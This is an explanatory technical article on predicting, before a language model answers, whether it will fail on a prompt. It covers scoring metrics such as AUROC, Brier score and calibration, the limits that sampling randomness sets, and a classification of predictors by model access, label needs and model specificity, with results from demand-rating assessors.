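# Predicting where language models fail before they are run: access, training cost and model specificity

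## What it means to predict a failure before the model runs

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Some of its answers are wrong, and a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one. Failure prediction estimates, before the model answers, how likely it is to get the prompt wrong. Whoever runs the model can then reject the prompt, send it to a stronger model, add reference documents, or ask a person to handle it.

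The target model is the model under study. The prompt is $x$, and $v$ is the grade of the target model's answer, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A predictor is any procedure that takes $x$ and, without access to the answer, estimates $P(v = 1 \mid x)$, the probability that the grader will mark the answer correct. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such predictors, defines the task almost identically.

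A predicted probability of failure means little until someone has fixed the grading rule and the number of attempts. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer, or if two automatic measures put its wording and meaning close enough to the reference. A stricter rule would turn some of those successes into failures, even with the same model and prompts. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) grade models on a single answer, on the most common answer among several, and on whether any of several answers is right. A model that fails a question on one attempt may succeed when it gets five.

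### From the prompt to the first token

Software first splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list, drawing on the lists of earlier tokens, so the numbers for a token come to reflect the text before it. A token's list at a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last token's hidden state at the top layer. A forward pass is one complete computation from input to next-token probabilities.

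The forward pass over the prompt is called prefill. The whole prompt is available at the start, so the hardware can process all its tokens in parallel, and at the end of the pass the model produces the first token of its answer. As *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes, each new token then goes back into the model to produce the next one, until a special token marks the end. This second phase has to run step by step because every token depends on the one before. The wait before any text appears is the time that prefill takes, known as the time to first token.

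*Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) describes prefill as limited by arithmetic, with computation in one of its main steps growing with the square of the prompt's length, and generation as spending most of its time moving data from memory. How much work a predictor can save if it needs the prefill but no generated text therefore depends on the lengths of the prompt and the output. If a short question leads to thousands of tokens of reasoning, rejecting the prompt after prefill avoids nearly all the work. If a long document needs only a one-word answer, most of the work is already done by then.

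### Three meanings of "before"

People use "before the model runs" for three different moments.

The earliest predictions are made before the prompt exists. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a description of concepts, for example a fact (the capital of Spain) and a language (Spanish), and estimates whether the model will fail on prompts that combine them, such as "la capital de España es". The method still runs the model, but on text that contains each concept separately, in this case the fact in English and general Spanish text.

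A prediction can also be made later, when the prompt exists but the target model has not processed it. The predictor then has only the prompt's text to work from. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) turn the prompt into numerical features, such as an embedding (a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a piece of text), and train a classifier on the target model's past grades.

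The last moment to predict a failure is after prefill and before the first token of the answer. By then, the model has computed hidden states for the whole prompt. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) use the hidden state at the final token of the question to estimate whether the answer will be correct. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model only through an online interface generally do not give.

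The line between predicting a failure before a run and during it is less clear for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reads hidden states up to 48 tokens into the reasoning and keeps only the cases in which the model has not yet stated an answer. Its predictor reaches an AUROC of 0.758 (a ranking score, defined below, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) in a small test with 45 wrong answers. This is too late to count as a prediction before the run under the definition used here, because the model has already begun to write.

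### Two neighbouring tasks

Checking a finished answer is different from predicting a failure, and usually easier. For prediction, *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) gives a judging model the target model's name and the question, and asks for yes or no. For checking, it also supplies the target model's response and asks for a percentage. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a position paper, calls the first kind of predictor anticipative and the second reactive, and acknowledges that a decision is easier once the output is available.

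How much it helps to wait for the answer depends on the task. Miftakhova and Zaytsev compared the best method that waits with the best that doesn't, on five models of up to about 9 billion parameters. On SQuAD, a set of questions with short answers, the method that waits scored between half a point and almost 11 points higher in AUROC, on a 100-point scale. On HotpotQA, where a model must combine several facts, the gap reached almost 14 points. They attribute this to longer answers and more complex reasoning, which leave more of the uncertainty to arise while the model writes. If so, the gap may well be wider for current large models that reason at length, but we can't confirm that from results on five small models.

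Predicting failure without seeing the model's answer still has advantages. The predictor cannot be misled by a persuasive wrong answer, and the operator can avoid spending computation on answers that would be wrong. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi and colleagues bar predictors from using the answer but allow them to use hidden states from the prompt.

The other related task is forecasting average scores. Researchers have estimated a model's score on a whole benchmark (a standard set of graded test questions) from its number of parameters or the computing power used to train it. Even an accurate forecast of 75% doesn't identify which quarter of the questions the model will fail. One method, TinyBenchmarks, comes closer. It runs a new model on a small selection of questions to estimate the full score, and it also estimates the probability that the model will answer each question correctly. But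 as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper, it can do this only for questions where earlier models' answers have already been graded. It therefore can't estimate this probability for a user's new question.

### Why a weaker but predictable system can be safer

Pacchiardi and colleagues use the example of two driving systems to argue for predicting whether a model will fail on a single prompt. One system always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other fails less often overall, but its failures follow no pattern. Drivers can avoid the first system's failures by taking over at dusk, but they can't prevent the second system's failures because they don't know when to take over.

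A weaker model whose failures can be predicted may be a better choice than a stronger one whose failures cannot, provided that errors are harmful enough and someone is available to handle the prompts the model would get wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one model is right on 90% of prompts and fails at random, while another is right on 80% and a predictor identifies exactly which prompts it will fail on. Let $c$ be the loss from an undetected error and $r$ the loss from handing a prompt to a human. The average loss per prompt is $0.1c$ for the first model if the operator accepts every answer, and $0.2r$ for the second if the operator hands over every predicted failure. The weaker model is therefore better when $c$ is more than twice $r$, which is plausible for a medical dosage and doubtful for a film recommendation.

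Predictability cannot be the only aim, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* says that predictability should take priority over performance, but its formal treatment looks for a balance between the two for this reason.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent (a model that acts in several steps, often with tools) that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. They scored the reliability of 15 models on two benchmarks. Their definition of reliability includes predictability, as well as consistency across runs and under changed conditions. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose. The paper dates from February 2026, so it does not cover the newest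 models.

Operators also cannot rely on their own intuition about where a model will fail. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 forecasting challenge in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than random guessing.

### How to score a predictor

Suppose a predictor assigns ten prompts success probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The target model then answers all ten, failing on the four prompts at 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and succeeding on the other six.

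AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher score, with ties counting half. Here there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The failure at 0.8 outranks the successes at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the failure at 0.5 outranks the success at 0.4, so four pairs are in the wrong order and the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the share of failures, so AUROC is convenient for comparing predictors across models of different accuracy.

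But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example leaves the AUROC at 0.83, even though the score for one prompt falls from 95% to 47.5%.

The Brier score catches that. It is the average squared distance between the prediction $a(x_i)$ and the grade $v_i$ over $n$ prompts:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a(x_i)-v_i\bigr)^2$$

The success predicted at 0.95 adds 0.05², or 0.0025, and the failure predicted at 0.8 adds 0.8², or 0.64, the largest single contribution. The total is 1.665, which gives a Brier score of 0.1665, where 0 would be perfect. A predictor that gives every prompt 0.6, the model's average success rate, scores 0.24. The halved scores get 0.27, which is worse than that constant guess.

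A Brier score on its own is hard to compare across models. If a model is right 95% of the time, a constant prediction of 0.95 already scores 0.0475 without distinguishing between prompts. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also report Winkler's score, a rescaled version on which the constant guess gets 0 and a perfect predictor gets 1. Winkler's score for the ten prompts is 0.29.

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so the model should succeed on about 80% of the prompts given a success probability near 80%. The usual check sorts the predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the success rate. In the example, the five highest predictions average 0.84 and the model succeeded on four of those five prompts, while the five lowest average 0.40 and it succeeded on two of five. These figures are close, but ten prompts are far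 too few to judge calibration. Calibration alone is also weak evidence that a predictor is useful, because a constant guess of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated here and has an AUROC of 0.5.

An operator mostly wants to know how many prompts the model can safely take on. The accuracy-rejection curve answers this. Reject every prompt below some threshold, compute the model's accuracy on the rest, and repeat for every threshold. The predictably valid region is then the largest share of prompts that the operator can accept while the error rate among them stays within a chosen tolerance. For the ten prompts:

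| Prompts accepted | Lowest score accepted | Failures among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | 0.5 | 2 | 29% |
| 8 | 0.4 | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.3 | 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 4 | 40% |

At a tolerance of 20% the operator can accept six prompts, so the region is 60%. At 10% it shrinks to 30%, because the confident mistake at 0.8 rules out every larger selection. Mistakes near the top of the ranking reduce the region most, and a predictor can make them and still have a respectable AUROC. The region also depends on the target model, because a more accurate model has fewer failures to exclude. In practice the operator has to choose the threshold on prompts with known grades, and the intended error rate holds for later prompts only to the extent that they resemble those.

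### The limit set by random sampling

Language models often choose each token at random, according to the probabilities they assign to the possible tokens. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, and at temperature zero it always picks the most probable one. Above zero, the same model may answer the same prompt correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. A predictor should therefore estimate $p(x)$, the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ correctly, and no predictor can do better than to output $p(x)$ exactly.

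Even a predictor that outputs the exact probability $p$ that a model will answer a prompt correctly can still have some expected error. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of $p = 0.7$, where always predicting 0.7 yields an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, the lowest possible. In general, the lowest expected score for a prompt is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when the model is always right or always wrong and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the two are equally likely.

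AUROC has a matching ceiling. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) illustrates it with an imaginary set of coding tasks, half of them easy, with a 0.9 chance of success, and half hard, with a 0.1 chance. A score that separates the two perfectly reaches an AUROC of 0.90, and no prediction made before the run can do better. The example also shows that a high AUROC can come entirely from the mix of easy and hard tasks, since the same score would do no better than chance on the easy tasks alone.

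Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set the temperature to zero and assume that repeated runs then give the same result. That may be nearly true for short trivia answers, but it fails for long agent runs. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, compared two runs of one coding model at temperature zero and found that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail. If a task passes with probability $p$, two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so half the share of flips estimates the Brier floor, which is about 0.06 here. Flips tend to concentrate in borderline tasks. When *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same agent five times on 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 had mixed results.

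Shi and Assunção measured how much of the variation in outcomes is random in older models. They used a public collection in which two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, had each attempted 522 coding issues at least four times. The difficulty of the issue accounted for 53% of the variation, and differences between runs of the same model on the same issue accounted for 42%. No predictor that works before the run can explain that 42%. Recent models may well vary less between runs, and they plan to repeat the measurement on those models.

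Lugoloobi and colleagues report that a single temperature-zero answer is generally easier to predict than an answer that involves sampling, but their figures on mathematics problems are more mixed. For one small model, the AUROC was 0.84 for single answers and 0.76 for the majority among five samples. For a larger related model, the two were about equal, at 0.79 and 0.80. For a third model, the majority answer was easier to predict, at 0.85 compared with 0.68 for single answers. A majority vote averages out some of the randomness in sampling, which may explain the mixed results.

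Randomness also makes the labels used to train and test predictors unreliable. A label records whether the target model succeeded on a given prompt, and it usually comes from one run. Miftakhova and Zaytsev show that one run can mislead, because the most probable answer may be correct even when most of the probability lies on wrong answers. They sample ten answers per prompt and use the share that are wrong, which they prove is the lowest-variance unbiased estimate of the error probability. The standard error of that share can still be as large as 0.16 with ten samples and 0.07 with fifty. Each sample requires a full run of the target model, and someone has to grade it.

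## Three questions that sort the methods

A predictor that needs no labels avoids the expense of running the target model thousands of times and grading its answers, but it may need the model's hidden states, which outside users of a closed model usually can't read. Three questions cover most of these trade-offs: whether the prompt must pass through the target model, whether the predictor needs labels, and whether its scores hold for only one model.

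One formula covers all three. For a target model $m$ and a prompt $x$, a predictor's score has the general form

$$a_m(x) = f_\theta\bigl(x,\ h_m(x),\ d_m\bigr)$$

Here $h_m(x)$ is whatever the target model computes while it reads the prompt, such as hidden states or the probabilities it assigns to the prompt's tokens. Information about the model from outside this prompt, such as its size or its grades on other prompts, is $d_m$, and $\theta$ is the set of numbers a developer fits in advance, such as a classifier's weights. Most predictors leave out at least one of these.

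The prompt must pass through the target model if the predictor $f$ uses $h_m(x)$. The predictor needs labels if the developer fits $\theta$ to them. It is shared if the same $\theta$ serves several target models, and model-specific otherwise. In practice, all three answers are matters of degree.

### Must the prompt pass through the target model?

The access question is about what a method needs when a new prompt arrives. An assessor's developer has to run the target model on many training prompts, but the finished assessor can score a new prompt without running the target model on it.

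Some methods need only part of the prefill. A probe that reads layer 20 of a 40-layer model needs only the first 20 layers, so the software could stop there and save about half the prefill on every rejected prompt. If the operator accepts the prompt, the model continues from layer 20 and almost no computation is wasted. Other methods need more than one ordinary pass. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) measures, among other things, how much each token helps the model predict the next one. This requires scoring the next token a second time with the earlier token left out.

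If a method needs to run the prompt through the target model, whoever uses it needs the right access to that model. Surprisal (how improbable each token is under the model) requires an interface that returns probabilities for the prompt's own tokens, and hidden states generally require the model's weights. The company that runs a closed model has both kinds of access, but a customer or an outside auditor may not, and so may be unable to use the method.

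### Does the predictor need labels?

Labels are grades of the target model's answers, so getting them requires running the model. A benchmark's answer key and other data about the prompts do not count as labels. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a language model rates 16,108 test prompts on 18 scales, which cover demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of particular fields. None of the resulting 289,944 ratings is a label, because they describe the prompts regardless of which model will answer them. Zhou and colleagues get labels by running a target model on the same prompts and grading its answers. They then train an assessor to predict those grades from the ratings.

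Many assessors require a large set of labels for each target model, but somebody else may already have collected them. Pacchiardi and colleagues built *PredictaBoard* from published results for 41 models, 38 of which came from a public leaderboard of open models. An operator whose model is on such a leaderboard can train an assessor on those benchmark prompts without running the model. The operator has to collect new labels for a private model or for prompts unlike those in the benchmarks.

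A method can also use a few labels from the target model and many from other models. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2024) test a new model on a small set of reference prompts (about 100, as their paper's title suggests) and combine its grades with earlier models' results on other prompts.

Some methods fit no weights to labels but still use a few labels to choose settings. Lu and colleagues, who predict failures from the angles between a model's internal representations of concepts, use a 10% validation set to decide which layer to read. An operator also needs some graded answers to set a rejection threshold, even for a predictor that uses no labels. The table below therefore counts a method as needing labels only if its developer fits weights to them, although collecting labels to choose a layer or a threshold also takes work.

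### Do the scores hold for one model only?

The answer depends on what counts as one model. *PredictaBoard* treats three versions of GPT-4o as three target models, each with its own assessors. This is a sensible default because an update can repair some failures and introduce others. A stricter definition would also include the instructions that the operator places before every prompt, since Pacchiardi and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt can produce wildly different results.

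A shared predictor can still give different scores for different models if it receives a description of the model along with the prompt. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) describes the training data for such a predictor, which it calls an assessor. Each row contains the features of one test item, the features of one system (such as its size) and the system's score on that item. A single assessor learns from all the rows, so results for one system can inform its predictions for another. The experiments used tabular data and conventional statistical models, and one of the datasets, on software effort, came with 255 regression models. Even *PredictaBoard*, with 41 language models, offers far fewer systems from which to learn how a model's features affect its failures.

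Shared predictors also differ in how much information they need about a new model. Some, such as the 2024 method of Pacchiardi and colleagues, need a few test results. Others might need only a description, so they could in principle cover a model that nobody has built yet. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls this property hypotheticality and lists it among the choices to make when designing a predictor.

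The simplest shared predictors give each prompt one score for all models. This works only to the extent that the models fail on the same prompts. If one model answers prompt A correctly and fails on prompt B, while another does the reverse, any single ranking of the two prompts will be wrong for one of the models.

### Two senses of "model-agnostic"

Researchers call a method "model-agnostic" in two senses, and only one of them means that the predictor is shared.

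In the weaker sense, a method is model-agnostic if anyone can repeat its procedure on any model. The baseline assessors in *PredictaBoard* are agnostic in this way. They take the prompt's text as input and don't use the target model's internals, so Pacchiardi and colleagues could apply the same procedure to all 41 models. They combined four ways of turning text into numbers with three types of classifier, which gave twelve assessors per model and 492 pairs of a model and an assessor. A forty-second model would need twelve new assessors, all trained on its own grades.

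In the stronger sense, one fitted predictor works for many models without refitting. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) describe a filter that determines whether an input reaches a model. They call the filter predictor-agnostic because it can be trained separately and then combined with any model ("predictor" in their usage means the model that does the original task). An operator who replaces the model can keep the filter, though its performance with the new model would still need to be checked.

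The two senses of "agnostic" are easy to confuse. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* contrasts the predictors it advocates with a model's own uncertainty estimates, on the grounds that the predictors do not depend on one model and can be applied to others. This contrast holds only for predictors that are agnostic in the stronger sense. In the weaker sense the two hardly differ, since anyone with the necessary access can compute uncertainty estimates for another model too.

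The stages of a single method can be agnostic in different senses. The ratings that Zhou and colleagues collect are agnostic in the stronger sense, because they serve every model without change. The assessor trained on those ratings is agnostic only in the weaker sense, because each new model first has to answer the test prompts to provide new labels.

### Earlier ways of sorting the methods

In *Training on the Test Set*, Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) introduced the assessor, an estimator trained on test results that gives the probability of a result from a profile of the system and a description of the problem. *Assessor Feedback Mechanism for Machine Learning Model* (2024) lists the five properties that the original proposal requires. An assessor must be anticipatory (it predicts before anyone uses the system), autonomous (it has no access to the system's internal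 workings), granular (it makes a prediction for each input), behavioural (it accounts for traits that emerge in deployed systems) and distributional (it draws on a population of systems).

These properties are one set of answers to the three questions. The prompt does not pass through the target model, the assessor needs labels, and those labels come from several systems. Later researchers have used "assessor" more loosely. The baseline assessors in *PredictaBoard* are each trained on a single model, and its rules allow predictors that read hidden states, which an autonomous assessor could not do. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also propose giving every deployed system its own assessor, which suggests they did not consider sharing essential. Under the narrower definition used here, an assessor must read only the prompt's text and learn from the target model's grades, but it may serve any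 number of models.

Hendrickx and colleagues sort methods by how information flows between the target model and the part that decides to reject, which they call the rejector. A separated rejector shares no information with the target model at prediction time. A dependent rejector uses the target model's output or other properties. An integrated rejector and the target model form a single model that has "reject" as one more possible answer. Only the separated type clearly avoids running the target model.

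This scheme was not designed for language models, and probes fit it awkwardly. A probe depends on what the model has computed but does not need its answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare methods that estimate a language model's uncertainty to integrated rejectors, because the prompt has to pass through the model. But a probe added to an already trained model is not trained jointly with it, so "dependent" seems the better description.

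The survey also helps show why access and labels need separate questions. Hendrickx and colleagues write that people typically use separated rejectors only to detect novelty, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Such a rejector compares the input with the training data and uses no information about the model's mistakes, so it misses errors on familiar kinds of input. An assessor for a language model is also separate from the target model when it scores a new prompt, but it has been trained on the target model's past failures, so it can learn that the model often gets a common type of arithmetic question wrong. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise argue that training on a model's observed successes and failures gives more powerful predictors.

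*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to covering all three questions. It separates predictions made before the output from those made after it, and classifies them by who or what makes them: a person, the system itself, or an external model prompted or trained on evaluation data. It also notes that predictions can concern one system or many. But it does not distinguish external models that read only the prompt from those that read the target model's hidden states.

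### The eight combinations

None of these schemes sorts methods by all three questions, so the table below combines the separated rejector from Hendrickx and colleagues, the assessor from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, and *PredictaBoard*'s rule that a predictor may use a model's hidden states but not its answers.

| Must the prompt pass through the target model? | Does the predictor need labels? | One model or several? | Example |
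|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Several | A filter that rejects prompts unlike a reference collection, the separated rejector of Hendrickx and colleagues |
| No | No | One | Angles between concepts in the target model, as measured by Lu and colleagues (rare) |
| No | Yes | Several | An assessor that also receives a description of the model, as in Romero-Alvarado and colleagues |
| No | Yes | One | An assessor on text embeddings, such as the baselines of Pacchiardi and colleagues |
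| Yes | No | Several | One target model's uncertainty about a prompt, used for itself and for a closely related model (rare) |
| Yes | No | One | The average probability that the target model assigns to the prompt's tokens, with no classifier on top |
| Yes | Yes | Several | One classifier fitted to token-probability statistics from several models (hypothetical, rare) |
| Yes | Yes | One | A probe on hidden states, such as that of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |

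Someone who can reach the target model only through a text interface is mostly limited to the methods in the first four rows, except for measuring concept angles, which requires the model's hidden states.

### Why three of the combinations are rare

Sharing a predictor between models is difficult when the prompt has to pass through the target model, because the numbers one model produces mean something different in another. If two models use hidden states of different lengths, the weights of a probe for one cannot be applied to the other. Even if the lengths match, nothing makes separately trained models store the same information in the same position. Token probabilities are easier to compare across models, so the hypothetical classifier in the table uses them, but models split text into tokens differently. A long word may be one token in one model and four in another.

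A method that uses no labels and requires each model to process the prompt can hardly be shared across models. For example, an operator can compute average token probabilities for ten models, but this gives ten scores per prompt, each describing the model it came from. The models share only the procedure, unless the operator computes the score from one target model and uses it for others too.

Some methods use a small open model as a stand-in for a large closed one. Signals from the small model help predict the large model's failures only if the two tend to fail on the same prompts. Labels from the large model can test that assumption and correct for some of the differences. Such a method counts as one in which the prompt does not pass through the target, however many of the small model's layers it uses. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe earlier work in which a smaller external model could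 reject almost half of the failures of much larger language models before the larger models were run. But when they fine-tuned small language models to predict the success of others for *PredictaBoard*, these performed worse than simpler classifiers on text embeddings. It is therefore unclear how far stand-ins can be trusted, especially when the target is a current frontier model and the stand-in is far weaker.

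The remaining rare combination is a predictor for one particular model that uses no labels and doesn't require the model to process the prompt. It needs another source of information about that model. Lu and colleagues use the model's hidden states on other text. A novelty filter could use the model's training data, but developers of large language models seldom publish theirs, and a filter built on public data would not be specific to one model. A user's hunch about what a chatbot will get wrong doesn't belong here if it rests on having watched the chatbot fail, because the user has then been collecting labels informally.

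### Deciding the hard cases

An assessor built on text embeddings runs a neural network on every prompt, and some of the *PredictaBoard* baselines call an embedding model sold by OpenAI. The prompt still does not pass through the target model, so the answer to the access question is no. The embedding model has its own cost, and using it may send confidential prompts to another company.

Mi and colleagues call their method "input-only" because it does not use the target model's answer, but it still needs a pass through that model to get its features, which are the model's token probabilities for the prompt. It also needs labels, because its classifier learns from the target model's errors. They present the method as suitable for models available only through an interface, but it works only with interfaces that return those probabilities.

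Concept geometry, the method of Lu and colleagues, never runs the target model on the combined prompt, so the answer to the access question is no. But it needs the model's hidden states for the separate concepts, so most users of closed models can't use it. It is label-free only if choosing a layer doesn't count as training, and in their experiments on language models, Lu and colleagues also tested only cases where the model had succeeded on the separate parts.

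Another method is to ask the target model whether it will be able to answer a question. The model processes the prompt and may generate a few tokens, but the method still predicts failure in advance because those tokens are a forecast rather than an answer. Simply asking requires no labels, but fine-tuning the model to make these forecasts requires grades of its past answers, so the fine-tuned version belongs with the probes.

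## Predictors that read only the text of the prompt

An assessor works from the prompt's text alone, so it can reject a prompt before the target model runs. Saving computation was an early motive for building assessors. The small external model mentioned earlier, which could reject almost half of larger models' failures, comes from *Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022). In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi and colleagues report that the approach worked on certain tasks and also almost halved computing costs. The saving is hard to judge without knowing how many prompts the assessor rejected that the larger models would have answered correctly, because rejecting half of all prompts at random would also remove about half of the failures.

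### How to build an assessor

The developer first runs the target model on prompts with known answers and grades each answer. For *General Scales*, Zhou and colleagues ran 15 target models on prompts from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the answers against the reference answers. The researchers dropped about 12% of the prompts because the two graders did not clearly agree on GPT-4o's answer. They also checked 100 of the grades by hand and found that 98 were correct.

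Next, the developer turns each prompt $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, its features, and fits a classifier that maps the features to a probability of success. The simplest common choice is logistic regression:

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \phi(x) + b)}}$$

The weights $w$ determine how much each feature raises or lowers the prediction, and $b$ sets the starting point. Suppose $b$ is 2 and there are two features: the prompt's length in hundreds of words, with a weight of −0.5, and whether it contains the word "integral", with a weight of −1.5. A 200-word prompt without "integral" gets 2 − 1 = 1, which the formula turns into a success probability of 0.73. A 200-word prompt with the word gets 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38. Training chooses the weights that make the recorded grades most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights so that the classifier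 does not fit chance patterns in the data.

To score a new prompt, the software computes the features and applies the formula. A fair test of an assessor uses prompts it was not trained on. Zhou and colleagues split their prompts into ten parts, trained on nine, scored the tenth and repeated this until they had scored every part.

### From word counts to fine-tuned models

The features limit what the classifier can learn. Those that take the least compute are counts of words or short word sequences, known as n-grams. A classifier that uses them can learn that a model does badly on prompts containing "integral", but it can't apply this to a prompt about "the area under a curve", even though the task is the same.

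Crude features may still be useful if the operator wants an estimate for a whole group of prompts. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) trained error predictors on one domain and used them to rank others by expected accuracy. The domains were tweets from 15 American cities and reviews from 15 product categories. The simplest predictor was a logistic regression on n-grams. Language models given examples of the target model's right and wrong predictions ranked the domains more reliably than measures of how far the text had drifted from the training data. Rankings were also more reliable when the true differences in accuracy were large. Another predictor, a fine-tuned version of the small language model RoBERTa, also takes the target model's chosen label as input, so it is not an assessor in the sense used here.

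Unlike word counts, word embeddings capture similarity in meaning by giving similar words similar numbers. GloVe and Word2Vec assign one list of numbers to each word, and fastText also uses fragments of words, which helps with unfamiliar words. Averaging these lists is a common way to represent a whole prompt, but it discards word order, so "Is Ann taller than Bob?" and "Is Bob taller than Ann?" get exactly the same features. Newer embedding models, such as those sold by OpenAI, process the text as a whole and can keep some information about word order.

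A developer can also train a small language model to find its own features. Zhou and colleagues replaced LLaMA-3.1-8B's next-token output with a single success-or-failure output, then trained the model on prompt text and the target model's grades. Such a model can learn subtle patterns, but some may hold only in the training benchmarks. For instance, it may learn to recognise the format of a benchmark on which the target does badly.

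### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales* uses 18 demand scales. Eleven concern cognitive abilities, such as verbal comprehension and logical reasoning, and five concern knowledge, from everyday customs to the natural sciences. The other two are atypicality and volume. Atypicality measures how unlikely the task is to have appeared in books, tests or online, from which the target model might have memorised the answer. Volume measures how long a competent person would need to complete the task. A prompt with ten easy additions requires no more skill than a prompt with one, but it gives the model ten chances to make a mistake.

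A nineteenth number, unguessability, gives the chance that a guess will be wrong, so a question with four options gets 75%.

Each demand has a level from 0 to 5, where 5 means "5 or above". As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can solve a task at level $l$, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The knowledge scales run roughly from elementary school to graduate education. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a puzzle that begins "if all A are B, some B are C, no C are D" may reach level 4 on logical reasoning but stays at 0 on understanding other minds because it involves no minds.

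GPT-4o assigns the levels. For each scale, it receives the prompt to rate and a description of the levels, with three example tasks per level. It reasons step by step, then gives the level as a whole number. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 items, with three people rating each item, and settled large disagreements by discussion. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with the human consensus averaged 0.86, and the lowest value was 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences.

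The 19 numbers then go into a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. A tree might first split the training prompts by whether the demand for logical reasoning is at least 4, and then split those that meet this threshold by whether atypicality is at least 3. The splits continue until each group is small and contains similar prompts. For a new prompt, the tree finds the matching group and predicts the share of its prompts that the target model got right. The forest grows each tree on a different random sample of the data and averages their predictions. Unlike a plain logistic regression, it can learn how demands combine without anyone specifying the combinations in advance. For example, a target model may handle hard reasoning and obscure knowledge separately but fail when a prompt requires both.

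### How well the demand ratings predict failure

Zhou and colleagues compared this assessor with a random forest on averaged GloVe embeddings and with the fine-tuned LLaMA model. They measured ranking by AUROC and calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gap between prediction and success rate over ten bins of equal width, with larger bins counting more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\,\bar{a}_k - \bar{v}_k\,\bigr|$$

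Here $n_k$ is the number of prompts in bin $k$, $\bar{a}_k$ is their average prediction, and $\bar{v}_k$ is the share the target model got right. A perfectly calibrated predictor scores 0.

They ran three tests. In the first, the test prompts came from the same tasks as the training prompts. In the second, they withheld whole tasks from training, such as olympiad geometry, but other tasks from the same benchmark could stay in. In the third and hardest, they withheld entire benchmarks. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate target models.

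| | Demand ratings | GloVe embeddings | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Familiar tasks, ECE | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| New tasks, AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New tasks, ECE | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| New benchmarks, AUROC | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| New benchmarks, ECE | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Training time per target model | 4 seconds | 160 seconds | 300 GPU hours |

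On familiar tasks, a predictor that uses 19 interpretable numbers ranks prompts as well as a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, and its probabilities are better calibrated. On new benchmarks, it is the best at both ranking and calibration. Its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04 means that a predicted 90% is typically off by a few percentage points, whereas the other two assessors are off by more than ten on average.

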